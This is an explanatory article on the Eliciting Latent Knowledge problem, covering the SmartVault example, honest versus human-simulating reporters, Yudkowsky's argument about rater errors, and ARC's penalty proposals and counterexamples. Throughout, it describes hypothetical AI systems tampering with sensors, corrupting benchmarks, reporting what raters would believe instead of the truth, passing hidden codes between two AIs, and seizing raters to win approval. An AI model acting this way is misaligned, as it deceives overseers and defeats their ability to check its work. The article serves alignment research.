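# Eliciting Latent Knowledge: will an AI trained on human labels report what it knows or what a human would believe?

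## The problem: two reporters that give the same answers in training

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained AI model to report what it has worked out about the world, including facts that the people who trained it cannot see. This knowledge is "latent" because the model uses it internally to make predictions, whether or not it puts any of it into words. The problem belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, set it out in December 2021 in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The problem remains open, and in 2026 the AI company Anthropic still counted it among the alignment tasks that people find hard to supervise.

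The problem arises because developers train such models to match answers or scores from human raters, who can label only what they can judge. When the model understands events better than the raters do, training might produce a model that reports what it has worked out or one that reports what a rater would think. The two can give the same answers in every case the raters can check.

### The SmartVault

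Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond and is full of sensors and actuators such as trap doors and robot arms. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to combine the actuators to stop a skilled thief, so the owner hands the controls to an AI system.

The core of that system is the predictor. It takes the camera footage so far and a possible plan (a sequence of actuator movements), and predicts the footage the camera will record if the vault carries out the plan. People judge whether the outcome in the predicted footage looks good. Another model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure goes through many plans and executes the one whose predicted footage that model rates highest. The design is attractive because a good plan may be far too complicated for people to follow,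 but they can easily judge a picture of a diamond on a pedestal.

Ranking plans by how the footage looks is also the search's weakness, because a plan that protects the diamond scores no higher than one that swaps it for a convincing fake or feeds the camera a picture of it. The search can select a faked feed even if no part of the system intends to deceive. It may even favour a faked feed because, as Christiano (2021) points out in *My research methodology*, a fiction staged for the cameras can look much better than any future the AI could really bring about. In his more everyday example, an AI that designs a computing cluster corrupts the benchmarks its developers use to estimate the cluster's performance.

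The owner could install more cameras, have them watch one another, or send a human inspector into the room. ARC does not object to these checks but will not rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat all these checks at once, and because an owner who keeps adding them to guard the diamond against the vault's own AI is in an arms race with that AI.

ARC's alternative starts from what the predictor must already contain. Suppose the predictor correctly forecasts the footage both when a plan ends in a faked feed and when a working camera shows an empty pedestal after a theft. Its internal computation must then distinguish plans that leave the camera showing the real room from plans that don't. This inference holds only if the predictions are correct. A predictor that doesn't model how cameras fail would wrongly forecast footage of an empty pedestal when the feed is faked,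 and it would have no latent knowledge of the tampering to elicit. ARC doesn't formally define "knowing" and offers only informal signs of it. The main one is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and that the model predicts well because of this tracking.

So ARC proposes adding a reporter to the model. The reporter takes a question in words, together with the predictor's internal state, and returns an answer. If a trustworthy reporter answers "no" to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", the raters can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works. ARC also wants the model with a reporter to predict about as well and run about as fast as the model without one, and to take a similar amount of computation to train.

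### Training on the easy cases

The obvious way to train a reporter, which ARC calls the baseline, is to use situations that people fully understand. A weak AI operates the vault, with plans simple enough that anyone who watches the footage and reads the list of actions can tell what happened. It sometimes tries to tamper with a sensor, but only in ways that a rater will spot. Raters answer questions about these episodes, and the developers train the reporter to match their answers, hoping that it will also answer honestly about plans that no rater can follow. Christiano and colleagues grant that this hope is plausible at first sight, because the predictor already understands the scene and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer.

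The training objective shows where the trouble lies. Write *b* for the footage before the plan, *a* for the actions, *v* for the footage afterwards, *q* for the question and *z* for the predictor's internal state. Training adjusts the reporter *r* so as to make the average of

H(*b*, *a*, *v*, *q*, *r*(*q*, *z*))

as small as possible, where H is the penalty that a person gives the answer. The person grades on the footage and the actions. The internal state *z* reaches the grade only through the answer itself, and the diamond's true position does not enter the formula at all.

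To find out what kind of reporter this might produce, ARC assumes that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables in which arrows run to each variable from those it directly depends on, called its parents. Each variable has a table that gives the probabilities of its values for every combination of its parents' values. In *Bayesian Networks*, Mooney describes inference as fixing the observed variables and computing the probabilities of others.

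Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives an example of a Bayesian network in which either a fire or tampering can set off an alarm. The alarm makes people leave the building, and an observer reports, not always correctly, that they are leaving. The probability of tampering is 0.02 before any evidence comes in and 0.399 after the report. If there is also smoke, a fire accounts for the report and the probability of tampering falls to 0.028; if there is no smoke, it rises to 0.501. Nobody observes the tampering itself, but its probability changes because the network connects it to the report and the smoke.

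The predictor's net works in the same way but is far larger. It contains the early footage, the actions, the later footage, and many hidden variables that connect them, such as the location of the diamond and the voltage on a wire. The predictor takes the early footage and the actions as given, infers the hidden variables, and uses them to predict the later footage. The human's net has different hidden variables. A rater takes both pieces of footage and the actions as given, infers the hidden variables in the human's net, and uses them to answer questions.

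### What each reporter computes

ARC wants a reporter it calls the direct translator, which converts the values the predictor has inferred for its own hidden variables into values for the human's. In ARC's example, the human net has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "Inside the SmartVault", "Inside a robber's pack" and "Out of the country". The predictor may instead have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. The direct translator finds the diamond among these points and sets the human variable to the option that matches its coordinates. It then answers the question as a person with those values in mind would. ARC concedes that it cannot specify such conversion functions in general, or even show that they always exist, and it considers only cases where the right conversion is clear.

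The human simulator ignores nearly all of this and takes only the early footage, the actions and the forecast of the later footage from the predictor's state. It uses human inference to work out what a person would conclude from these, fills in the human net with those conclusions, and answers from that. Its answer is therefore what a human *would* believe after seeing the same evidence, rather than what a human *should* believe, which is the direct translator's answer.

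Suppose a thief fixes a perfect picture of the diamond in front of the camera and walks out with the diamond in a pack. The vault's own plan made this possible, through a series of actuator movements that no rater could follow. The predictor's net places the diamond inside the pack and a sheet of printed paper in front of the lens, while the footage it forecasts shows a diamond on a pedestal.

The direct translator looks up the coordinates, sets the human variable to "Inside a robber's pack", and answers that the diamond is no longer on the pedestal. The human simulator reasons as a rater would from the predicted footage. Suppose a rater puts the odds against such a convincing fake at a thousand to one. A safe diamond and a perfect fake produce the same footage, so watching it doesn't change those odds, and the human simulator answers that the diamond is still there. The predictor's state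 includes the printed sheet, but the human simulator doesn't use that information.

ARC also built a version exact enough to write as code, set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. The predictor knows the rules and keeps a probability P(*h*) for every cell history *h* that fits the evidence. The humans of this world see only the number of live cells in large blocks of the grid, and they explain the changing counts with objects that stay put, flicker or travel. Asked how probable it is that a certain object is at a certain place and time, the two reporters compute:

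- **Direct translator:** the sum of P(*h*) over all histories in which the cell pattern that makes up the object really is at that place and time.
- **Human simulator:** the sum over all histories of P(*h*) × P_human(object at that place and time, given the counts that *h* would produce).

Both formulas use the predictor's probabilities. In the human simulator's, though, the cells matter only through the counts that a human would see.

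For the diamond, the answers to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" come out like this:

| Episode | In the training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind an obviously fake picture | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect picture | No | No | Yes |

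On the first three rows, both reporters give the same answers as the raters, so they have the same loss. Which one training produces therefore depends on the method's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on one solution rather than another that fits equally well, and nobody knows in advance which reporter that bias favours. (If the raters make a mistake that the human simulator copies, the human simulator has the lower loss.) None of this proves that the baseline would fail in practice, but it does mean that perfect performance in training is no evidence of honesty on the last row, the one the owner cares about. If training does produce the human simulator, the search will again favour plans that fool the camera, and the reporter will confirm what the camera shows.

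*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) still explains the problem by contrasting a "direct translator" with a "human simulator."

### The builder and the breaker

The argument against the baseline is one round of a game that ARC uses as its research method. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a possible world in which it might go wrong. In this round, the predictor and the human use different Bayes nets in that world. The builder says what the reporter should do there, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder may then press for details and try to show that the breaker's story is inconsistent. If the builder can't show this, they have to propose a new strategy.

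A counterexample has to meet three conditions:

1. The model understands the question. It is enough that it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about the terms.
2. The answer is plainly wrong. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs is a clear case of robbery; one who replaces its carbon atoms one by one over many years is not.
3. The model knows that the answer is wrong. The best sign of this is that it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while its reporter denies that the event took place.

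The perfect picture in front of the lens meets all three. Breakers also ignore silly failures, such as a reporter that answers correctly until 2022 and then outputs "banana", because ARC expects ordinary training techniques to prevent them.

These conditions restrict the problem to straightforward questions, which ARC calls the narrow version. If people believed that bad air, or "miasma", causes flu, ARC would not count a muddled answer about miasma as a failure, because the human concept is too vague for any answer to be clearly right. But if someone secretly replaces a chair with an identical one, "it looks the same because nothing has happened to it" is false, regardless of how the AI represents chairs. Christiano and colleagues think that narrow answers may be enough for safety, because an AI that reliably keeps people safe gives them time to work out the harder questions.

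Critics of the method usually object that no neural network is a tidy Bayes net. Christiano replies that powerful models will probably take some steps that resemble Bayesian updating, and that he has seen no alignment proposal that works *because* a model is messy. A strategy that fails in the tidy case is therefore unlikely to work in the messy one. This is a fair reason to want the simple case solved, but it is little evidence of how often real training would produce a human simulator. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* says that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

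ARC still works on the worst case, mainly because it fears running out of time. A method that depends on people catching the AI's tricks might work until the AI becomes too capable for them, then fail quickly and with little warning. Researchers can also test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. Christiano put the chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 per cent, and thought that even a failed search would probably reveal the hard cases. By early 2022 ARC had a counterexample to every strategy it had thought of, including several penalties meant to favour the direct translator. It was offering outsiders between $5,000 and $50,000 for a strategy that would force the breaker to find a new counterexample.

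## Yudkowsky's view: rater errors are the core problem, and better labels only move them

Real raters make mistakes. The two reporters would otherwise fit the training labels equally well, but any mistake that the human simulator copies makes it fit them better than the direct translator does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, considers this the core problem, and described it five years before ARC's report.

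### Pointing at a strawberry

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, imagines developers who want an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. To teach it what a strawberry is, one person places various objects on the pedestal, and a second person, User2, presses a button when they see a strawberry there. The button presses are the labels. Each press comes at the end of a chain of causes: a farm grows the strawberry, someone carries it to the pedestal, User2 sees it and classifies it, and User2's finger pushes the button.

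Concepts from any part of this chain can fit the training cases well, including "things from strawberry farms", "things that make User2 think of a strawberry" and "events that end with a button press". Where their predictions differ, concepts further down the chain fit the labels better. Suppose User2 slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. Neither strawberries nor User2's beliefs explain that label. A model of whatever presses the button can explain it, because it can include the fact that presses are more likely when there is a banana peel on the control-room floor. Similarly, if a plastic strawberry gets into the training set, a model of what User2 takes for a strawberry predicts the label better than a model of strawberries does. These later concepts fit the ordinary cases just as well, since real strawberries still cause button presses.

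ARC's human simulator is a concept of this later kind, because it follows the rater's judgement of the diamond rather than the diamond itself. Experiments wouldn't lead the AI back to the intended concept. If it built a plastic strawberry to test whether fakes count, User2 would press the button, confirming that they do. Developers could forbid the AI to use its model of User2, but Yudkowsky warns that its concept of a strawberry might then become so complicated that it contains a model of User2 anyway. The problem may also appear late, because an AI could understand strawberries long before it understands psychology.

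In 2016 he still thought machine learning might solve the problem. For example, an algorithm might keep everything it infers about User2 in one part of its causal model. He also proposed a toy test in which a simulated User2 makes regular mistakes and the AI can press the button itself.

### The two claims of item 20

By 2022 he was much more pessimistic. His *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* lists reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Item 20 starts from the premise that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". Some of these errors occur because people say what they think they ought to say. For example, many people will say there is no limit to what society should spend to save one child from leukaemia, though no society could act on that answer.

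Item 20 makes two claims, which need separate arguments:

- **Prediction:** the model that best predicts human answers also predicts the errors in them, so it has learned something about human psychology as well as about the matter in question.
- **Maximisation:** an AI that perfectly learns what humans reward, and then perfectly maximises it, kills them.

The claim about prediction implies no danger by itself, because a model that forecasts survey answers, mistakes included, is just a good model of survey answers. The claim about maximisation adds a system that searches hard for whatever gets the highest rating. According to item 18, that would be deadly because an AI can get a high rating by deceiving or replacing the people who give it, as well as by doing what they want.

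Yudkowsky presents item 20 as a fact about the environment that holds for any learning algorithm. This is true of the *best* predictor of human labels. Actual training stops at a good predictor, and whether it learns the raters' errors depends on how much predicting them improves the fit, compared with whatever else the training method favours.

### What fifty wrong labels are worth

In a made-up example, raters answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions about the SmartVault and get 50 wrong in a predictable way. Each reporter assigns a probability of 99 per cent to its own answer. The loss on a label is −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the reporter assigned to the rater's answer. This is 0.0145 bits when the reporter and rater agree and 6.64 bits when they disagree.

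| | 9,950 correct labels | 50 predictably wrong labels | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 144 bits | 332 bits | 476 bits |
| Human simulator | 144 bits | 1 bit | 145 bits |

The direct translator loses about 6.6 bits more on each wrong label, or some 330 bits in all. Suppose training also penalizes each reporter by the number of bits it takes to describe it. The direct translator then wins only if its description is more than 330 bits shorter than the human simulator's, which is only about 41 characters of plain text. But collecting more labels with the same error rate helps the human simulator, because the direct translator's loss grows with the number of errors while the difference between the two descriptions stays the same. With a million labels, the direct translator would be some 33,000 bits behind.

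Unpredictable errors have no such effect. If raters hit the wrong key at random 50 times, neither reporter can predict those errors, so both lose the same amount and remain tied.

A reporter might also fall between the direct translator and the human simulator, translating honestly except where it has learned that raters make a particular kind of error. If that exception takes fewer than 330 bits to describe, this reporter beats the plain direct translator, which is why it matters that the errors are "compactly describable". It would copy only the kind of error it had seen, whereas a full human simulator would also copy errors that the raters had no chance to make in training.

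A labelling error rate of one in 200 can lead to a much higher rate of bad plans once a search uses the reporter to choose them. Suppose all 50 wrong labels come from episodes in which raters mistook a glint of light on the empty pedestal for the diamond. Training teaches the reporter to answer "yes" when it predicts a glint, and the search then looks for plans that get a "yes". If one plan in 10,000 stops a skilled thief, and one in 200 lets the thief escape with the diamond but leaves a glint, about 98 per cent of the plans that pass are bad.

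### ARC's remedies for imperfect data

Christiano and colleagues accept the point about prediction. In an appendix on data errors, they write that keeping the human simulator from gaining an advantage requires, in some sense, "zero systematic error". They cite Yudkowsky's strawberry page for the view that this is the core obstacle, but disagree because they see several promising ways to remove or tolerate errors.

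One proposal is a more forgiving loss. A reporter that has to imitate raters exactly is penalised whenever it fails to match an arbitrary feature of their answers. Developers could instead generate an alternative to each answer and penalise the original only if a rater finds it unambiguously worse. An honest answer would then be penalised only where a rater is confident and wrong. This works badly for probabilities, since a rater can't easily say that an estimate of 10 per cent was unambiguously worse than one of 90 per cent, even once the outcome is known. ARC suggests drawing many sample outcomes from the model to estimate its probabilities.

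An AI critic would also point out to raters how they might be mistaken. If a rater becomes unsure, the developers leave the case out. The critic doesn't have to be right, as long as raters remain sure about enough cases, and ARC thinks that error rates as low as one in a billion may be achievable for those cases. In the example above, if the critic's objections led developers to leave out 45 of the 50 wrong labels, the direct translator's handicap would fall from about 330 bits to 33.

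If a handful of labels is still enough to push training towards the human simulator, those labels must have an unusually large influence on the reporter's answers in confusing situations. Developers can estimate that influence mathematically, then discard the labels or recheck them more carefully. Rechecking every label this way would take too much work, but rechecking a few is feasible.

All this assumes that training would favour the honest reporter if the labels were perfect. If it would, there is some margin for error. In the example, an advantage of 400 bits in simplicity would outweigh 60 predictable errors. A reporter that needs only 10,000 examples can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000, as long as the technique that makes it learn so quickly doesn't itself favour the human simulator. If training favours the human simulator even with perfect labels, there is no margin,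 which is why ARC put inductive bias before data quality.

The remedies could plausibly work for mistakes that somebody can suspect or a critic can explain. They help less when everyone available is confident, wrong and unable to follow the correction, and a search over very complicated plans is likely to find such cases.

### Three attempts at better labels

Developers could also take their labels from someone who understands more than an ordinary rater. Christiano and colleagues follow this idea through three versions.

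In the simplest version, a trusted person operates the vault by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the episode. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and exploits one. An observer thinks of three others, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the label wrong, while the direct translator gets it right. But the observer could have understood the trick if the operator had explained it, so a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, one who checks for all hundred weaknesses, will also match the labels. It fails only later, when the AI corrupts the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no human knows.

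So perhaps AI assistants should teach people such facts. Researchers have proposed training assistants for this through debates between AIs, or by breaking hard tasks into pieces that people can check. ARC assumes for the sake of argument that these methods work, but objects that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network step by step to reduce its loss, may acquire some knowledge with far fewer resources than any process that has to make people understand it. A more powerful successor to AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, might take far fewer resources to train than a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does. ARC wants a method that needs few resources beyond those of ordinary training, so they may run out before people know everything the predictor knows. A reporter that simulates the best-informed human these resources can produce would then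 fit every label.

The most speculative version, imitative generalization, tries to close that gap by letting an algorithm do the learning. The algorithm searches for the change to the human's Bayes net that would let people, with AI help, make the best predictions. People then adopt the improved net and use it to label episodes. ARC hopes this search would find as much as gradient descent does with the same amount of computation. However, the net that predicts best may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People who adopt it could predict the footage very well and still be unable to tell from the net whether the diamond is safe.

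This is ontology mismatch, a difference between the concepts a model uses to represent the world and the concepts humans use. In the standard example, people think in terms of solid objects and the AI in terms of atoms. ARC considers this kind of mismatch useful to think about but unlikely. An AI might also forecast social change from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any one person believes. ARC worries most about mismatches too messy to describe in terms of higher-level or lower-level concepts. As evidence, it cited the large language models of 2021, in which researchers could recognise some computations but not others.

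People might recognise the right translation once they saw it. ARC compares this to aliens giving us the program that simulates our universe. We might find ourselves in the running program within a few years, even if discovering its rules through science would have taken tens of thousands. But ARC can't yet say how to verify a proposed translation for an arbitrary net, and a naive search for one that satisfies human judges may lead to the human simulator again.

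None of these three counterexamples requires a wrong label in the training data. Better labels move the point where errors begin from the limit of what an observer notices to the limit of what the best-informed person could understand. This supports Yudkowsky's view that relying on humans for labels is the weak point, but it also shows that removing every error from the training set would not be enough.

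### Lethal or merely costly?

Even if a search exploits rater errors, they could cause some loss without being fatal. In the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), Eli Tyre asked John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, why people wouldn't just lose a little value in some places if ratings were slightly off in a predictable direction.

Wentworth replied that a small error everywhere would be harmless, but that ratings are wildly wrong in some places. Even in everyday life, they are poor evidence of what people want. A visitor to a theme park may spend 95 per cent of the day in queues, yet queues make up perhaps 30 per cent of the memory. Tyre suggested that a trillion examples of happy situations might specify the concept on every dimension that matters. Wentworth agreed that an AI would learn roughly the human concept of happiness, even without labels. But he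 doubted that training would make the AI pursue happiness, because pursuing high ratings earns more reward wherever the two differ during training. Once powerful, such an AI might stage the few scenes that a rater would look at, or lock the raters into suits that make their fingers press "thumbs up".

Tyre objected that raters would punish anything of that sort in training, so the AI should learn not to do it. Wentworth answered that an AI with an accurate model of its own training would leave simulated raters alone because the real ones were watching and would mark it down. The same reasoning would lead it to seize the real raters when it could. Tyre concluded that safety needs an intermediate degree of generalisation. The AI has to generalise from "don't stab people" and "don't shoot people" to something like "respect people's bodies", but not as far as "do whatever gets a high rating".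 Wentworth expects a general intelligence to pursue its goals by searching over a model of the world, which favours the rule about ratings. Tyre replied that GPT-4 was already fairly general and looked more like a pile of overlapping heuristics, and he ended the exchange only partly persuaded.

The mathematics is also inconclusive. In a comment on *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one reader writes the rating as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is true value and *X* is error. If extreme values of *V* are common enough compared with extreme values of *X*, choosing the highest *U* also yields a very high *V*, however strong the selection. Another reader answers that the cleanest results assume *V* and *X* are independent, and that they are not independent in the classic failures, where a plan that fools the raters has a large error because its true value is low.

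Wentworth also reads item 20 narrowly, as the claim that people die *if* an AI optimises hard for their ratings. That leaves open whether training produces such an AI. He understands Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, to think that an AI might come to value happiness itself rather than the labels. Turner could be right without contradicting item 20.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) comes close to Yudkowsky's view. He doesn't mention item 20 by number, but he accepts that imperfect data will lead training to favour models that predict the process behind the labels. He adds that even if the errors in training are unimportant, the AI will copy human errors in unfamiliar situations, "leading to catastrophic outcomes". He is more hopeful about the remedy. He expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments before the stakes become fatal, and he prefers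 reward functions that become smarter along with the AI they train. He and Yudkowsky disagree less about the danger of copied errors than about how much warning and time people will have to deal with them.

Tyre thought a complete solution to ELK might make ratings safe enough, since the AI would then know nothing that its raters didn't. Wentworth answered "maybe", because a plan may have effects that the AI never considers, in which case there is no knowledge to elicit. He added that even with omniscient raters, happiness and high ratings would coincide in every training case, so some other factor, such as simplicity, would determine which of them the AI came to pursue.

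## ARC's view: even perfect labels would not be enough

ARC starts from the case in which raters never make a mistake. The two reporters then tie on the training data and inductive bias decides between them, so Christiano and colleagues try to create a bias towards the direct translator on purpose. They add a regularizer, a penalty that depends on how the reporter works rather than on what it answers. In the notation of the baseline, training now makes the average of

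H(*b*, *a*, *v*, *q*, *r*(*q*, *z*)) + λ × *R*(*q*, *z*, *r*)

as small as possible. H is still the penalty a person gives the answer, *R* is the new penalty, and λ is a positive number that sets its weight (0.1 in ARC's sample code). With error-free labels, the two reporters' total losses differ only by λ times the difference in *R*, so any *R* that is even slightly lower for the direct translator would favour it.

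ARC considered five penalties and found a counterexample to each.

### Shorter and faster reporters

Developers could penalise complexity, for example by penalising the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters. The human simulator must contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, whereas the direct translator needs only a description of how the predictor represents each human concept, which might well be shorter. Training a separate reporter for one narrow question, such as which places contain diamonds, could widen this difference in complexity, because a human simulator would still need the whole model of human reasoning to answer it well.

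Penalising longer programs fails if the predictor is very large. The human simulator's length depends on the human model, which stays the same size however big the predictor gets, while the direct translator's length has no obvious limit. To count the people in a room, the translator might have to work up from fields to atoms, molecules and solid bodies before it reached anything a person would recognise. Similarly, in the Game of Life version, the description of an object's exact cell pattern grows in proportion to the number of cells, but the rules people use to predict how the object moves grow more slowly. For large enough objects, the direct translator is the longer program, so the penalty favours the human simulator.

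A penalty on computation time looks more promising. The human simulator has to run inference through the human Bayes net to answer even a single question, while the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred. Lookups take longer in a bigger predictor, and could take very long in a net with 10¹³ variables. But if the questions require hard inference, the direct translator might still be faster, because it reuses work the predictor had to do anyway.

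The counterexample is a training set in which human inference is easy. The human simulator's running time is then fixed, and if the predictor is big enough, the direct translator is slower. Adding very hard problems doesn't necessarily help. If the footage shows an encrypted message, neither reporter can read it. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a cleverly chosen dataset would give the direct translator a lasting advantage, and they left the question for further research.

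### What the reporter reads

The predictor works out the later footage last. A human simulator needs that footage, but a direct translator can stop as soon as the predictor has worked out where the diamond is. Developers could therefore penalize the reporter for its own computation and for all the computation that goes into the variables it reads. Suppose a fake screen hides a thief taking the diamond, and the screen later rips. The direct translator can report that the diamond is gone once the predictor has inferred the theft. The human simulator needs the predictor to work out whether the screen will rip, because that determines what a person watching would believe.

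In the counterexample, a very competent thief rigs the camera before any theft, so that it will always show a safe diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. At that point the theft is still uncertain, but people are already certain to believe that the diamond is safe. A reporter asked whether the diamond will be safe can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it finds good evidence either that it will be or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, training may produce a reporter that uses it.

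ARC's fourth penalty relies on the fact that a direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might check whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would be meaningless in another net. A human simulator reads only the footage and the actions, so it works with any predictor that stores these in the same way. Developers could penalise a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with. To estimate that number, ARC's algorithm measures how easily a second training run can find another predictor that fits the reporter's answers.

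A human simulator can get around this penalty by including a description of one predictor. Before each answer, it makes a random spot check against that description and outputs nonsense if the predictor doesn't match. It then works with only that predictor, which gives it the best possible score, and the checks take little time. The description makes the simulator longer, but only slightly if the predictor is simple to describe. For example, a simulation of every atom in the vault has an enormous number of variables, but they all obey the same few laws. A program that translates from such a predictor could also be very long, so this case might defeat both this penalty and the penalty on complexity. ARC did not consider the question completely settled, because a good predictor must also describe the initial state of the world, including the people in it, and that description can't be short.

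### Comparing answers across cases

The last penalty is for suspicious patterns in the reporter's answers across many inputs. In ARC's example, a robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault intervenes. Under some plans, the vault has a 1 per cent chance of stopping the robber and a 1 per cent chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened.

Some of these plans have a feature, *X*, that looks harmless but is the first step in corrupting the camera, such as reading the same memory location over and over. The predictor has learned this and assigns a 49 per cent chance of tampering when *X* is present. People can notice *X* but don't see why it matters, so they still put the chance at 1 per cent. The predictor therefore gives the diamond about a 50 per cent chance of looking safe in these cases, while people give it about 2 per cent.

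The human simulator combines the predictor's forecast of the footage with the explanation a human would give for it. In half the cases with *X*, it has to explain why the diamond looks safe. People think tampering and a successful defence are equally likely explanations, so it reports each in about 25 per cent of all cases with *X*. But either explanation is enough alone, so it almost never reports both. If the two events were independent, they would occur together in about 6 per cent of cases (25 per cent of 25 per cent).

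| Given *X* | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | under 1% | about 6% |
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | about 0.5% | about 0.5% |

The missing overlap is an artefact of human inference, and developers could penalise it. Honest answers might also be somewhat negatively correlated, for instance if the vault has the resources to defend the diamond or to tamper, but not both. In cases like this one, however, the human simulator's answers would have a stronger negative correlation.

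A bad reporter could learn to pass this check too. It could start from the human simulator's answers, search for places where such a correlation would show up, and adjust its answers to push the correlation the other way. It might then look *more* consistent than the direct translator. To do this it has to find where human expectations are wrong, but it needn't run the whole predictor. If the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human net, a model twice the size of the human net might reveal enough of the errors with a tiny fraction of the computation. Christiano and colleagues called their argument against this penalty "very far from watertight", and they thought some consistency check might still make honesty take much less computation than any other policy.

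Most of these counterexamples depend on a predictor so much larger than the human model that the computation a bad reporter does with the human model is negligible by comparison. The penalties might still work on the models people build. ARC said that if it had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, it would train many reporters with different penalties and different data, and treat a plan as unsafe if any of them reported tampering.

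### What 197 outside proposals added

ARC ran a prize contest in January and February 2022. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. The winning proposals forced ARC to find new counterexamples, but none solved the problem, and most submissions took approaches ARC had already considered.

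The largest group of winners wanted to train a reporter whose answers are useful to a second AI. A simpler idea is to reward answers that vary with the predictor's state, since only the direct translator answers differently for a safe diamond and a perfect fake. But a human simulator could vary its answers without being any more honest, by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories a person would find plausible.

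The second AI is supposed to prevent this. In the most common version, it reads the reporter's answers and tries to guess the predictor's internal state, and the reporter earns a reward if the guess is good. An AI with limited computing power can do little with random-looking answers, but a plain description of events should help it a lot.

However, the two AIs could communicate through a hidden code. The reporter might choose between "the diamond is safe" and "the diamond remains safe" to convey one bit of information unrelated to the diamond. Developers can block this by allowing only a few fixed answers and requiring the answers to be consistent with each other. But a reporter might still encode its message in details that people can't check, such as events on the dark side of the moon. Developers could leave out irrelevant questions, but where tampering is possible, the footage always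 leaves some relevant details open. Even the answer to "Did anyone tamper with the camera?" could be part of the code. ARC awarded prizes to these proposals because its counterexample had to assume that a reporter could send such messages efficiently, which is uncertain.

Another winning proposal required the reporter to be continuous, so that a small change in the world produces only a small change in its answers. Suppose a robber repeatedly puts up a screen showing a fake picture of the room, taking one second the first time, half a second the next, then a quarter, and so on. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two camera frames. Very little has changed since the ninth attempt, so the direct translator gives nearly the same answers. But the human simulator switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe", because a person watching can no longer see the screen go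 up.

To penalise such jumps, developers need a measure of how much the world has changed. The obvious measure, how much the predictor's state has changed, can mislead them. A predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, and inserting the word "not" would then barely change its state but greatly change the world it describes. In that case, an honest translation would jump more often than a dishonest one. The world can also jump, since a slight difference in a ball's momentum may put it somewhere quite different a few seconds later.

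Other proposals limited how much of the predictor's state the reporter could read, or compressed the state first. ARC gave counterexamples to these too, though it thought compression would make a bad reporter's task considerably harder.

One winner proposed using the reporter to intervene in the predictor's computation. Developers would make the smallest change to the predictor's state that changes the reporter's answer to one question, for example from "the door is locked" to "the door is open". They would then rerun the rest of the prediction and ask people whether the reporter's other answers still made sense. A bad reporter could pass this test by reserving a small part of the state as a signal. The smallest change would then be to write "suppose the door is open" there, and the reporter would answer as a person imagining an open door would.

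Another proposal was to train a sequence of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors and to penalise only the difference between each reporter and the next. For a simple enough predictor, honest translation may be the easiest way to answer, and each later step might be too small to make a switch to human simulation worthwhile. ARC notes that many machine-learning researchers similarly expect a model that is honest early in training to stay honest, because small updates are enough to preserve honesty.

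ARC's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second, fundamentally different way of predicting. In the Game of Life, it might first track individual cells and later also track moving objects. The new method can start with a very small weight, so the predictions change smoothly, but the direct translator needs a complete second dictionary from the start. Adding a human simulator for the new method may be simpler than adding this dictionary. The reporter would then be honest about some of what the predictor knows and simulate a human about the rest.

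### From penalties to explanations

In the 2021 report, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent. No solution came in that year, but ARC's approach changed. ARC's favourite direction, already described in the report, was to examine *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. Suppose a reporter says that a diamond in the room after ten minutes will probably still be there after eleven. If the reporter is translating honestly, the reason may be a simple connection inside the predictor, perhaps a strong link between two neurons representing the two facts. A human simulator gives the same answer because it searches for a story that people would find consistent.

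In November 2022, Christiano developed this idea in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Developers would collect trusted episodes in which the camera shows the diamond because it is there, and find an explanation of the model's behaviour in those episodes. For each new plan, they would check whether the same explanation accounts for the predicted picture. If the picture came about another way, such as from a screen in front of the lens, they would reject the plan. They wouldn't have to translate the predictor's concepts into words or, therefore, choose between two reporters.

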